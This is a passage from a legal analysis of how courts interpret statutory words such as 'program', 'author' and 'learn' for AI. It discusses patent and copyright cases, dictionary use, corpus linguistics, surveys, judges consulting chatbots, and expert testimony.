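This answers Mann better than the Court of Appeal did. In the taxi model described earlier, the whole file is an instruction to multiply the distance by 2.99, but the parameter 2.99 alone is not an instruction. The Supreme Court likewise treated the whole network, including its structure and functions, as the program, rather than the weights alone.

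Training had produced the instructions, but according to the headnotes in IPPT's *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General* (2026), the court saw no reason to distinguish between instructions created by a computer and those created by a human. A trained network remains a program even if a manufacturer builds its final weights permanently into a circuit. The instructions still determine its results, even if those results surprise everyone.

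The company had lost the argument about "program", but it won the appeal on the words "as such". Since 2006, British courts had asked whether an invention makes a technical contribution beyond excluded matter, an approach called *Aerotel* after the case that set it out. The European Patent Office asks only whether the claim involves some piece of hardware, however mundane. The justices replaced *Aerotel* with the European test. Dalton (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Overrules Aerotel And Aligns UK Approach To AI* that they did so partly because countries that share a patent treaty should read it in the same way. Under that test, the company was not claiming a program as such, because a neural network needs hardware to run on and the claims also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device.

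The company still has no patent. The case went back to the hearing officer, who must first filter out the features that contribute nothing to the invention's technical character, then decide whether what remains is new and inventive. Dalton quotes a colleague, Andrew Moir, who says the decision in effect makes the old exclusion part of the test for inventiveness. The wide reading of "program" may have been easier to accept once so little depended on it, although the court's stated reasons for that reading do not depend on that.

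### Claims to trained models in the United States

The American patent statute allows patents on any new and useful "process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". Judges have added exceptions, including one for abstract ideas, but the law has no exclusion for computer programs. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, considered four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television stations carry which programs.

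Recentive said its models were different because they trained repeatedly and adjusted to new data. Judge Dyk replied that this is how machine learning works in general. A patent that merely applies generic machine learning to a new kind of data, without improving the model itself, claims an abstract idea and is invalid. The court did not rule out patents on improvements in machine learning.

The dispute in *Recentive* was about the judge-made exception, not about whether "process" or "machine" covers a trained model. Showing that a statutory word covers a machine therefore does not by itself decide the case. A system like Emotional Perception's could pass the first test in the UK but fail the first test in the US, though later UK tests might stop it for similar reasons.

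### "Author" in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused to register it. The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", and Thaler pointed to dictionaries that define an author as whoever originates something.

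In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Thaler. Judge Millett based her reasoning on how the Copyright Act treats authors. They own the copyright from the start, so they must be able to own property. The usual term of protection depends on how long they live. Their rights can pass to a surviving spouse and children, and a transfer needs a signature. Elsewhere, the Act treats machines as things that people use. Thaler had argued that a company can be the author of its employees' work although it has no lifespan or children. Millett answered that the Act says only that the employer is "considered" the author, so Congress had made a special rule for employers without changing the ordinary meaning of the word.

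The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The appeals court's ruling does not stop people from claiming copyright in work they make with the help of AI. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine, but the appeals court refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office.

### Which words stretch

The same word can cover a new machine in one statute and not in another. Victorian judges had to decide whether a bicycle was a "carriage" under laws older than bicycles. They held in 1879 that it was, under a law against driving carriages furiously, but in 1880 that it was not, under a law that charged carriages a toll. Leggatt recounts both cases in *News Corp* and quotes a later explanation that courts give the widest scope to a law protecting the public but not to a law imposing a tax.

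That explanation is too simple, because Leggatt also describes a case in which the Court of Appeal applied a tax statute's ban on advertising by offshore bookmakers to Teletext, an information service on television screens. The ban was meant to protect revenue, and screen advertisements threatened revenue as much as paper ones did. Exempting digital newspapers, by contrast, would have reduced the revenue that the VAT statute was meant to raise. It helps to ask whether extending a word to new technology would serve the statute's main aim or work against it. This is only a guide, since the exclusion for computer programs limits what patent law offers inventors, and the Supreme Court still read "program" widely.

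A more reliable test is whether the other provisions that use the word still work when applied to the new thing. If a cloned embryo is an "embryo", a regulator can license its creation like that of any other embryo. If a neural network is a "program", the patent exclusion operates as before. If a machine is an "author", provisions that refer to an author's death or children become hard to apply. Digital newspapers are a closer case. The VAT statute also exempted "covers, cases and other articles" supplied with newspapers, which suggests that "newspapers" meant physical objects, but Leggatt thought this proved little.

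Later legislation can also count against reading an old word to cover a new technology. In 2020 the British government "extended" the VAT exemption to electronic newspapers, and the majority in *News Corp* observed that this would have been unnecessary if the old word had already covered them. Asking a legislature to add AI to an existing statute carries the same risk, because an opponent can cite the amendment as evidence that the original words did not cover AI.

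## Using dictionaries

A court that reads a word as people understood it when the legislature passed the statute needs evidence of how people used the word then, and it usually looks first in a dictionary. Dictionary writers collect examples of how people have used a word and sort them into senses. Brudney and Baum, in *Oasis or Mirage* (2013), quote the linguist S. I. Hayakawa: "The writer of a dictionary is a historian, not a lawgiver." A dictionary can show that a sense existed, but not which sense a legislature had in mind, and it usually reveals little about how common each sense was.

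### Choosing a dictionary and a sense

A court must first choose the dictionary's date. A dictionary from around the time of enactment shows what legislators probably understood, while one from around the time of the lawsuit shows what the people who must obey the law understand now. After *New Prime*, the earlier date is the safer choice in the US Supreme Court. New uses take years to reach print, so Justice Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner advised judges to consult an edition published several years after the statute.

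General dictionaries draw on a wide range of writing and speech, while technical dictionaries cover a single field. *Black's Law Dictionary*, the leading American legal dictionary, relies on judges' opinions. A court should use a general dictionary for ordinary words and a technical one for technical words, but the justices have looked up common words such as "use" and "occur" in *Black's*.

A sense may be well established even if a small dictionary lacks it. In one popular desk dictionary, for example, the entry for "exercise" doesn't include the exercise of religion.

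Judges often assume that the first sense in an entry is the most common. In a 1998 gun case, Justice Breyer relied on the first definition of "carry" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and *Webster's Third*, which both list the oldest sense first. According to Brudney and Baum, none of the four general dictionaries that the justices cite most often puts senses in order of frequency.

### How the Supreme Court uses them

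The law professor Brudney and the political scientist Baum examined 695 Supreme Court decisions from the 1986 to 2010 terms on criminal, employment and business statutes. The majority opinion cited a dictionary to define a statutory word in 117 of them (16.8 percent). The rate rose from 8 percent in the first six terms to 28 percent in the last six. Over the whole period, it was highest in criminal cases, at 25.2 percent. Liberal and conservative justices cited dictionaries at similar rates in majority opinions, so the practice is not limited to textualists.

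In the 117 opinions, the justices defined 152 words and cited only one dictionary for 64 percent of them. They did not consistently choose dictionaries from the time of either the statute or the lawsuit. Forty percent of the opinions cited a dictionary from within six years of the statute's enactment, 45 percent cited one from within six years of the lawsuit's filing, and 26 percent cited neither. In two criminal cases decided two weeks apart in 2008, Justice Scalia used the *American Heritage Dictionary* to define "promotes" and *Webster's Second* to define "promote". The parties had offered dictionary definitions of the word in both cases, but none from the dictionary Scalia chose.

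Brudney and Baum conclude that the justices mostly use dictionaries to support readings they have reached on other grounds. Their data are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because a justice may consult ten dictionaries and cite only one. The data do show that the Court follows no consistent rule for choosing dictionaries, so a lawyer should check several and be ready to explain why they chose the one they cite.

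The study did not cover copyright statutes, but Brudney and Baum separately searched federal appeals court opinions that cite the Copyright Act of 1976. The word "dictionary" appeared in 20.8 percent of the opinions from 2002 to 2012, compared with 12.3 percent for all years. Dictionary arguments are therefore likely to come up in copyright cases about AI.

### "Modify" in *MCI v. AT&T*

A section of the Communications Act of 1934 required long-distance telephone companies to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission but let the Commission "modify any requirement" of that section. After competitors entered AT&T's market, the Commission made filing optional for every long-distance company except AT&T. In *MCI Telecommunications Corp. v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1994), five Supreme Court justices held that this change was too big to count as modifying.

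Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, quoted four dictionaries to show that "modify" means to change moderately or in minor ways. MCI, one of AT&T's competitors, relied on *Webster's Third*, which also defined the word as "to make a basic or important change in." Scalia replied that this sense contradicted virtually every other dictionary. He added that *Webster's Third* did not exist in 1934, the most relevant date, and that dictionaries from that year gave the narrow meaning.

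The point about dates was sound, but Scalia didn't apply it consistently. The first four dictionaries he quoted were editions from 1981 to 1990, and one of them was *Webster's Third*, which he was known to dislike. Merriam-Webster, its publisher, notes that his official portrait shows him with his hand on *Webster's Second*, the 1934 edition.

Three U.S. Supreme Court justices dissented. Justice Stevens pointed out that a 1934 *Webster's Collegiate* first defines "modify" as "to limit or reduce in extent or degree". That definition fits a filing rule that now applies to fewer companies. Scalia had cited the same page for the opposite conclusion. Stevens also noted that the decree breaking up AT&T's telephone monopoly, a major change, was called "Modification of Final Judgment", a title AT&T had proposed.

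A dictionary of the right date therefore did not settle the case. Scalia's argument from the rest of the Act was stronger. Other provisions, including those that let customers challenge unfair charges, depended on public rates. Congress had also barred the Commission from requiring more than 120 days' notice of a rate change. Congress is unlikely to have set that limit while letting the Commission abolish filing for almost every company.

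### "Interpreter" in *Taniguchi*

Kouichi Taniguchi sued a hotel in Saipan over an injury and lost. A federal statute lets courts order the losing side to pay the "compensation of interpreters", and the hotel asked for the cost of translating documents. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules courts cannot award cost of document translation* (2012) puts that cost at $5,000. Six Supreme Court justices held in *Taniguchi v. Kan Pacific Saipan, Ltd.* (2012) that an interpreter translates speech, so Taniguchi did not have to pay.

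Justice Alito, writing for the majority, surveyed fourteen dictionaries and concentrated on those in use in 1978, when Congress enacted the phrase. Many of them limited "interpreter" to someone who translates orally. The hotel relied mainly on *Webster's Third*, which defined an interpreter as "one that translates" and then, after the label "esp" (for "especially"), as a person who translates orally. Alito reasoned that the label marked the most common meaning, and that a definition broad enough to include translators of documents does not show that people ordinarily call them interpreters.

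Alito's distinction between a possible sense and the ordinary one is the most useful lesson of the case. But most dictionary entries don't indicate which sense is the usual one, as "esp" did here. Large collections of text, which the next section covers, can supply better evidence of ordinary usage.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, relied on the practice of trial judges, who had awarded the cost of translating documents for decades before and after 1978. SCOTUSblog reports that most federal courts that had considered the question read the statute the same way. Brudney and Baum think this practice should perhaps have counted for more than even a thorough search of dictionaries, because the provision is addressed to trial judges.

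The majority was probably right about the ordinary meaning of "interpreter", but fourteen dictionaries can't establish that a provision on court costs uses the word in its ordinary sense. Legal dictionaries wouldn't have settled the matter either, because they differed. The 1969 *Ballentine's* definition included written words, while the 1968 *Black's* definition referred to oral translation.

### The patent courts' experiment

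A patent ends with claims, numbered statements of what the owner can stop others from making, using or selling. The rest of the document, called the specification, describes the invention, often through one or two examples. Judges have to read the claims in light of the specification without limiting them to those examples.

In *Texas Digital Systems v. Telegenix* (2002), a case about color displays, the Federal Circuit put dictionaries first in interpreting patent claims. The judges described dictionaries, encyclopedias and treatises available when the patent issued as "unbiased reflections of common understanding", free from the influence of litigation. A court first collected the meanings these books gave a word, then used the patent to rule out those that did not fit. If several remained, the claim could cover all of them. The inventor could override a dictionary meaning only by clearly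 defining the word differently or clearly giving up part of the claim's scope.

The method made patents too broad, although it seemed objective and gave competitors a public source to check. General dictionaries are meant to record every use of a word, including obscure ones, and under *Texas Digital* each use that the patent did not rule out could widen the claim. In *Nystrom v. TREX* (2004), for example, the judges assembled the "full range" of meanings of "board" from several dictionaries and kept each one unless the inventor had disclaimed it. The result could also depend on which dictionary a judge chose.

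The full Federal Circuit abandoned the method in *Phillips v. AWH Corp.* (2005). Edward Phillips had patented steel wall panels, useful for building prisons, with internal steel "baffles". The trial judge found only angled baffles in the patent's text and drawings. He held that a baffle had to stand at an oblique or acute angle to the wall and form part of an interlocking barrier inside it. A divided panel of the Federal Circuit also excluded baffles at right angles, but reasoned that the patent's baffles were meant to deflect bullets.

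The full court disagreed, concluding from the patent's use of the word that a baffle could stand at a right angle to the wall. Some of the patent's other claims specifically required baffles at angles that deflect bullets, which would have been unnecessary if every baffle had to be angled. The specification also described other uses for baffles, such as supporting the wall and dividing the space inside it.

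Both sides had accepted a dictionary definition of "baffles" as things that obstruct a flow, and the court adopted that broad meaning because the patent confirmed it. Judges may consult dictionaries at any stage, even before reading the rest of the patent, but they must give more weight to the patent's own usage.

*Phillips* applies less directly to statutes, because an inventor describes the invention at length, while a legislature may use a disputed word only once. But a court can make the main error in *Texas Digital* just as easily with a statute. If it starts with every recorded sense of a word and requires the other side to exclude them one by one, it will usually read the law too broadly. Technical dictionaries don't solve this problem for new technology. *Phillips* quotes an earlier ruling that the dictionary "does not always keep abreast of the inventor".

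### "Learn", "train", "memorize" and "model"

The table paraphrases typical dictionary senses and doesn't quote any particular edition, so a lawyer would need to look up the exact wording. The last column gives the engineers' meanings explained earlier.

| Word | General dictionary, 1960s or 1970s | General dictionary today | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| learn | gain knowledge or skill by study or experience; find out | much the same, often with a separate entry for "machine learning" | adjust parameters to fit examples |
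| train | teach or drill; guide the growth of a plant; aim a gun | much the same, sometimes with a sense for AI systems | adjust a model's parameters to fit examples |
| memorize | learn by heart | much the same | retain specific training material so that it can be produced again |
| model | small-scale object; example to imitate; simplified or mathematical description | much the same, with computer simulations | parameters and the structure that computes with them |

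The general senses of "learn" and "memorize" require a mind. So does "train" when it means "teach", but a gardener can also train a vine, which has no mind. None of the senses of "model" here requires a mind.

In a copyright case, an AI company would rely on the dictionary senses of "learn" and "train" that apply to people, because they make training a model sound like educating a student. The copyright owner would cite the sense of "train" used for vines, which describes something a person does to an object. The owner would also stress that someone who has memorized a poem can repeat it word for word, though the company could reply that nobody calls that person a copy of the poem.

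In a wiretap case, the same company might need to argue instead that only a mind can learn the contents of a message, and that software has no mind. Its opponent could then quote what the company said about learning in the copyright case. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because "learn" has more than one sense, but the company would have to explain which sense it meant each time.

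Even a dictionary from the year a statute was passed may not settle what "model" means. The mathematical sense was already in use when Congress passed the Copyright Act of 1976, so a lawyer could cite that sense to argue that "models" in the Act includes a file of parameters. But the existence of that sense shows only that the reading is possible, and the neighboring words in the Act are evidence against it.

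"Train" and "memorize" appear more often in the evidence than in the older statutes, so their dictionary entries mainly help a lawyer anticipate what a judge may think an engineer means by them.

Three errors are common in dictionary arguments, and each has signs that a reader can check for:

- Shopping among senses: a brief quotes only part of an entry, or changes dictionaries from one word to the next without giving a reason. The remedy is to read the whole entry and compare it with several others.
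- Using an edition of the wrong date: the citation has no year, or a lawyer cites a current website for the meaning of a 1967 statute without explaining why today's usage matters.
- Treating a possible sense as the usual one: the argument is that a definition is "broad enough" to include something, or it relies on a sense that only one dictionary records. Relying on a sense because it comes first in the entry is a version of the same mistake.

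## Using text collections, surveys and language models as evidence of meaning

Dictionaries record which senses a word has but seldom how common each one is. Corpus linguistics, which studies word use by searching large, dated collections of real text, can help measure this. In *Judging Ordinary Meaning*, Lee, then a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Mouritsen made the main case for using it in court. They argue that a judge looking for ordinary meaning is asking which sense of a word is most likely in a given context, and that this is an empirical question linguists already have tools to answer.

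Judges mostly use two kinds of search. One lists a word's collocates, the words that most often appear near it. The other shows the lines in which the word occurs, so that a person can decide what it means in each one.

### A corpus study, step by step

Suppose a court wants to know how people used "learn" in the 1960s, when California passed its wiretap law. All the results in this example are invented.

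The researcher first chooses a question they can answer by counting, such as how often the subject of "learn" is a machine and how often it is a person. "Does 'learn' include machine learning?" is too vague. The researcher writes down the categories before searching, so that the results can't influence them.

The next step is to choose a collection by date and readership. The law binds everyone, so newspapers, magazines and novels are better evidence than computing journals. The Corpus of Historical American English sorts such texts by decade. Judges also use the Corpus of Contemporary American English, but it starts in 1990, which is too late here.

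A common verb like "learn" appears in far more lines than anyone can read, so the researcher reads a sample of 300. The researcher draws them at random because the first 300 on the screen might all come from one year or newspaper.

Two people then code the lines separately, following written rules and without knowing which answer helps which side. Say the first coder finds 12 machine subjects and the second finds 15, and they have 9 of these in common. They disagree about 9 lines and agree about 291, or 97 percent. That sounds better than it is. Nearly every line has a human subject, so two coders who guessed at these rates would agree 91.4 percent of the time by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

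(0.97 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.65

The coders' agreement has a kappa of 0.65, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it suggests that the coders found machine subjects hard to recognize. A third person settles the disputed lines and finds machine subjects in 3 of them, bringing the total to 12.

The result is 12 out of 300, or 4 percent. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error gives

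1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) = 0.022

so the interval runs from 1.8 to 6.2 percent. (Wilson's formula, which copes better with small percentages, gives 2.3 to 6.9.) The margin covers only the luck of the draw. If the third coder had settled every disputed line the same way, the result would have been 3 or 6 percent. If the researcher had searched computing journals instead, it might have been 60 percent, with an equally narrow margin.

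### Why a rare use can still be an ordinary one

A lawyer might cite the 4 percent to argue that machines fall outside the ordinary meaning of "learn". Such arguments assume that the more frequent sense of a word is the ordinary one and should control, which Herenstein (2017) calls the "Frequency Hypothesis".

How often a word is applied to something in a text collection depends on how much was written about that thing as well as on what the word means. Newspapers in the 1960s reported far more on people than on computers, so most uses of "learn" would have been about people even if the word had applied equally well to both.

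The 12 lines with a machine as the subject may use "learn" in different senses. One might describe a checkers program that learned from its own games, which is the engineers' sense. Another might report that a spy satellite had learned the position of some ships, which is the everyday sense of finding something out. If the legal question is whether a machine can find out what a message says, only the satellite line is relevant, and a few clear examples like it would show that writers could use "learn" this way for machines. The coders should therefore have recorded the sense of "learn" as well as its subject.

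Counting is more useful when a word has two separate senses and the court has to choose between them.

### Corpus evidence in court

In *State v. Rasabout* (2015), the court had to choose between two meanings of "discharge." Andy Rasabout had fired twelve shots from a car at a house with a rival gang member inside. The jury found him guilty on twelve counts of unlawfully discharging a firearm, but the trial judge merged them into one. Languagehat's *Corpus Linguistics in the Courts* explains that the dictionary didn't help because "discharge" can mean either to shoot or to unload. If it means to unload, emptying a magazine could be a single discharge.

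The Utah Supreme Court held that each shot was a separate crime. Justice Lee agreed, but based his reasoning on searches for how people use the word "discharge". According to Stanford Law School's *Justice Thomas Lee* (2015), a search of Google News found 43 articles from March to July 2015 that used the phrase "discharge a firearm". Lee also searched the Corpus of Contemporary American English, and concluded that people use "discharge" for single shots. The majority objected that neither side had argued the point and that judges have no training in linguistic research. Lee has conceded part of this criticism, and has listed sample size and agreement between coders among the problems to solve. The news articles were also published nearly eight years after the shooting, though the meaning of "discharge" probably hadn't changed.

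A year later, in *People v. Harris* (2016), Michigan judges searched the same collection and disagreed. Three Detroit police officers had lied to internal investigators about an assault by one of them. A statute barred prosecutors from using "information" that an officer gives under threat of dismissal, and the question was whether lies are information. The majority found that writers often pair the word with adjectives such as "false" and "inaccurate", and concluded that information can be untrue. Justice Markman, dissenting on this point, replied that when writers use the word alone, they nearly always mean something true. Both sides were probably right about usage, but they had framed different questions, and they could not learn from the corpus which one the statute raised.

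*Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Biden* (2022) shows how much can depend on a rare sense of a word. A 1944 public health statute allows federal officials to take measures such as "sanitation", and the government relied on it to require masks on planes and trains. Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle found 507 uses of the word from 1930 to 1944 in the Corpus of Historical American English. Most referred to cleaning something up, as in garbage disposal and sewers, and only about 5 percent to keeping something clean. She held that a mask was not sanitation because it cleans nothing, and partly for that reason she struck down the requirement nationwide.

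Mizelle chose the date and the collection well, and she looked at other evidence, including the neighboring words. But she didn't report having a second person classify the examples. More importantly, people in the 1930s wrote about garbage and sewers because cities spent a lot of effort on them, which doesn't show that "sanitation" excluded preventive measures. An appeals court later vacated the ruling because the mask requirement had expired, so the ruling isn't a precedent.

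Justice Alito suggested a different use for the method in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), which concerned whether a device that merely stores phone numbers is an "autodialer". The majority relied partly on a canon under which a phrase at the end of a list applies to everything in the list. Alito agreed with the result but doubted that the canon describes how people write. In "he relaxes and exercises vigorously", for example, readers take "vigorously" to describe only the exercise. Alito proposed that researchers might someday test such canons against a large body of English prose. He didn't attempt a search himself, but the idea is a good one because a grammatical canon applies to thousands of sentences, so researchers can check how often it holds.

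Courts have no agreed threshold for how common a use has to be. In the 1998 gun case mentioned earlier, Justice Breyer searched newspaper databases and was satisfied when perhaps a third of the sentences used "carry" for guns in cars. An Idaho court relied on a figure of 88.4 percent for the usual meaning of "disturbing the peace", according to Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020). Judges often run these searches on their own initiative. An early count in the Utah Bar Journal's *A Practical Primer on Law and Corpus Linguistics* found eleven judicial opinions that mentioned the method but only eight cases in which a party's brief had applied it. In *Garibay v. Johnson*, a 2025 Arizona case listed in BYU Law's *Legal Opinions*, Chief Justice Timmer called corpus linguistics "an intriguing possible tool" and invited the parties in future cases to test it against each other. That is the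 right approach, since the lawyers in *Health Freedom* could have coded the 507 lines too if they had seen them before the ruling.

### Asking people directly

At the oral argument in *Duguid*, Chief Justice Roberts wondered whether the most useful way to settle such questions would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. American courts already accept surveys in trademark cases, where the issue is what buyers think today. Unlike a corpus, a survey lets researchers ask people the disputed question directly. But researchers can't survey the public of 1967, and the answers can depend on how they word the question.

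Tobia, a law professor, used surveys to test the other methods. In the first experiment, 206 people decided whether each of ten things, such as a car, a bicycle and an airplane, was a vehicle. One group relied on their own understanding of the word. Another saw only a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something". A third saw only corpus data: a list of words that often appear near "vehicle" and some sample sentences. Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", for the last two groups so that they couldn't use what they already knew.

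In a later version of the study, 96 American judges, along with law students and members of the public, classified 25 things. Legal training made little difference. Every judge who relied on ordinary understanding called a bus a vehicle, but only 68 percent of those with the corpus data did. Most judges in the first group also counted an airplane as a vehicle, while 81 percent of those with the corpus data did not. The dictionary misled people in the other direction, toward counting too many things as vehicles. Most judges who used it counted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder, and about a third counted crutches.

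Tobia repeated the test with 2,835 people and ten words, including "carry", "weapon" and "interpreter". Across the experiments, people given only a definition or only corpus data typically got 20 to 35 percent of the answers wrong, measured against the group that used ordinary understanding. In the hardest cases, nearly all of them were wrong.

The corpus data pointed toward typical examples because people tend to call less typical ones by their specific names. A swimmer who sees a shark shouts "shark", not "fish", even though the swimmer knows that a shark is a fish. Writers likewise call an airplane an "airplane", not a "vehicle". Lee and Mouritsen found no line in which "vehicle" meant an airplane, and asked whether that was a possible sense of the word. Tobia calls this inference, that a use missing from the corpus may fall outside the word's meaning, the "Nonappearance Fallacy".

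In their reply, Lee and Mouritsen object that a survey gives no special access to what speakers know about their language, and that Tobia asked about single words without the sentence a statute would put them in. They also say that the corpus part of the experiment is flawed and that the fallacies attributed to them misstate their views, but they accept that the criticism shows they need to refine their methods.

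Some of this is fair. No judge has to interpret "ailac". A judge who reads corpus lines about vehicles also knows what a vehicle is, and Tobia acknowledges that the error rates apply only to someone who relies on the data alone. But the point about sharks doesn't depend on the experiment, and the reply about context applies equally to lists of collocates, which lack context too. Counts of typical uses are weak evidence that an untypical thing is excluded, and a new machine is nearly always untypical.

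In the surveys, people also split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle, and so did the judges. Some words may have no ordinary meaning that settles whether they cover a particular thing.

### Judges and chatbots

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, and his insurer refused to pay after a child was hurt on it. His policy covered "landscaping", and in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of that word. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion, reproduced in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), urging judges to consider whether chatbots could help with such questions. He argued that companies train these models on everything from novels and dissertations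 to gossip magazines and comment threads, so the models can predict how ordinary people use words.

Newsom used chatbots again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and his sentence would be longer if this had "physically restrained" the cashier. According to The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests*, Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each what the phrase meant. The answers consistently described tangible force, applied by direct contact or with a device. That would exclude pointing a gun, but earlier rulings bound the court to the opposite result, and Newsom accepted it. This time Newsom presented chatbots as an addition to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

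Asking thirty times was better than asking once because it showed how much the answers varied between attempts, but it did not show how much they would have varied if Newsom had worded the question differently.

Other judges have asked chatbots about facts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) recounts a 2025 case in the District of Columbia in which Judge Joshua Deahl asked a chatbot whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. He wanted to check a claim about common knowledge. A chatbot can answer such questions reliably and still be a poor guide to what a word meant to a legislature.

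Supporters say that chatbots are cheap and would give judges less room to pick whichever dictionary suits them. Pruss and Allen reply that judges still have discretion over how they derive a meaning from a chatbot's answer. Judges also may not normally discuss a case privately with one side or an outsider, and Scher (2026) argues that consulting a chatbot may break that rule. A judge could avoid this problem by showing the parties the questions and answers before ruling.

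Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that supporters of using chatbots as evidence of meaning have yet to show that the answers stay the same when small details of the question or settings change, or that they measure what they are supposed to measure. A chatbot produces a likely answer rather than searching its training text and counting. That answer may owe more to what dictionaries and online forums say about a word than to how people use it. The other side in a case can check a corpus result by reading the lines and recounting them, but it can only ask a chatbot the question again.

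### How the answers change with the wording

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes, wording the question about each one in nine ways. For example, they might ask whether John is covered, "yes or no", then change the order to "no or yes", then ask whether he is *not* covered. The answer stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

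A judge would get better results from chatbots than in these tests. Some of the wordings were double negatives that confuse people too, and most of the models were small and had little training in how to answer questions. The strongest was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since far surpassed. But even GPT-4 was consistent across all nine wordings in only 5 disputes. Without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent about a third of the time.

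The researchers also had answers from more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute. After they calibrated GPT-4's scale against these answers, its responses to the plain question matched the majority 83 percent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked and leaked, and the policy covered water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people did.

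Newer models do better on one of these problems. Purushothama and colleagues report a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others, who found that GPT-5 gave fairly consistent answers across wordings when allowed to reason first. Its answers still did not track people's closely. A judge who gets the same reply thirty times may therefore be too confident that it reflects ordinary meaning.

Other results are more favorable. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, tested GPT-4 on words from real court cases and found that it agreed with most laypeople on 78 percent of them. Martínez concluded that models can track the public's understanding at least as well as courts do. Comparing models with courts is reasonable because judges' intuitions are also fallible, and courts that don't use a chatbot often rely on flawed dictionary arguments instead.

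In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the part of Tobia's 2,835 participants, with realistic ages and backgrounds, and found no statistically significant difference between its answers about vehicles and the human ones. This result is weaker than it sounds because Tobia had divided the participants among ten words and four methods, so only a small fraction of them had judged "vehicle" by their own understanding. Tobia's article had also been public since 2020, so its results may have been in GPT-4o's training data. A simulated survey would be more convincing if it predicted the results of a real survey before they were published.

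### When the disputed word is "learn"

None of these experiments tested AI vocabulary, where chatbots have a further problem. Companies train current models on text from years in which "machine learning" became a widely known phrase, then train them further on how to answer questions, including questions about AI. Both steps could bias a chatbot toward the industry's sense of "learn", although nobody has measured by how much. In a suit against an AI company, the chatbot may be the defendant's own product, so the defendant would have shaped the evidence of what the word means.

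A chatbot's bias may not always favor the same side. For example, a company may have trained its chatbot to tell users that it does not learn from their conversations. That answer would help the company in a privacy case but be awkward for it in a copyright case. A party who offers a chatbot's answer as evidence should at least disclose the model version, every question and every answer, and also try models from companies with no stake in the case.

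Telling a chatbot to answer like a reader in 1967 does not fully solve the problem, because its picture of 1967 comes from the same training. Gries's *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation* proposes using much simpler models, including one trained only on American English from the 1950s, which predates the way AI companies talk today. These models produce embeddings, lists of numbers that place words close together if they appear in similar contexts. A researcher could measure whether "learn" was closer to "discover" or to "adjust" in the 1950s, and anyone with the same texts and settings could repeat the calculation. However, closeness does not show that two words mean the same thing, since opposites such as "hot" and "cold" also appear in similar contexts.

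## Using expert witnesses and agency readings

Dictionaries, text collections and surveys show how the public uses a word, but evidence of how engineers use it, or of what happens inside a machine, usually comes from expert witnesses. Courts limit what these witnesses may testify about. In 1859 the U.S. Supreme Court held that experts may explain terms of art but may not prove "the proper or legal construction of any instrument of writing", a passage it quoted in *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. Sandoz, Inc.* (2015). A computer scientist can therefore testify about what engineers meant by "model" in 1976, but the judge decides whether the Copyright Act of 1976 uses the word that way.

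### The evidence rules

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified expert testify if their knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a question of fact. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An opinion about what a statute means does not help in this sense, because the judge decides that question and tells the jury the answer.

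Rule 704 makes the boundary harder to see because it lets experts give an opinion on an "ultimate issue", a question the jury has to answer. The drafters' notes illustrate the boundary with a disputed will. A lawyer may not ask a witness whether the person who made the will had the capacity to make one, because capacity is a legal standard, but may ask whether that person understood what they owned and who would naturally inherit it. Lawyers in an AI case can break up a legal question in the same way. They can ask how much of a novel a model will print and what a user has to type to get it, rather than whether the model is a "copy" of the novel.

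Judges also check the expert's method. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they consider whether it can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, Baker and Hobart (2025) doubt that a review of an AI system can be credible unless the reviewers have the system's algorithm, parameters and training data.

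Stanford computer scientists built an algorithm to find tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and it outperformed doctors. Outside reviewers then found that it gave higher scores to X-rays whose edges showed that they came from a portable machine. Hospitals use portable machines on inpatients, who are more likely to be ill. An expert who testified that the algorithm had "learned to recognize tuberculosis" would have described what its builders intended but misled the court. Dellefave (2026), a litigator, expects lawyers to fight over access to such details before trial, with AI developers trying to protect their trade secrets.

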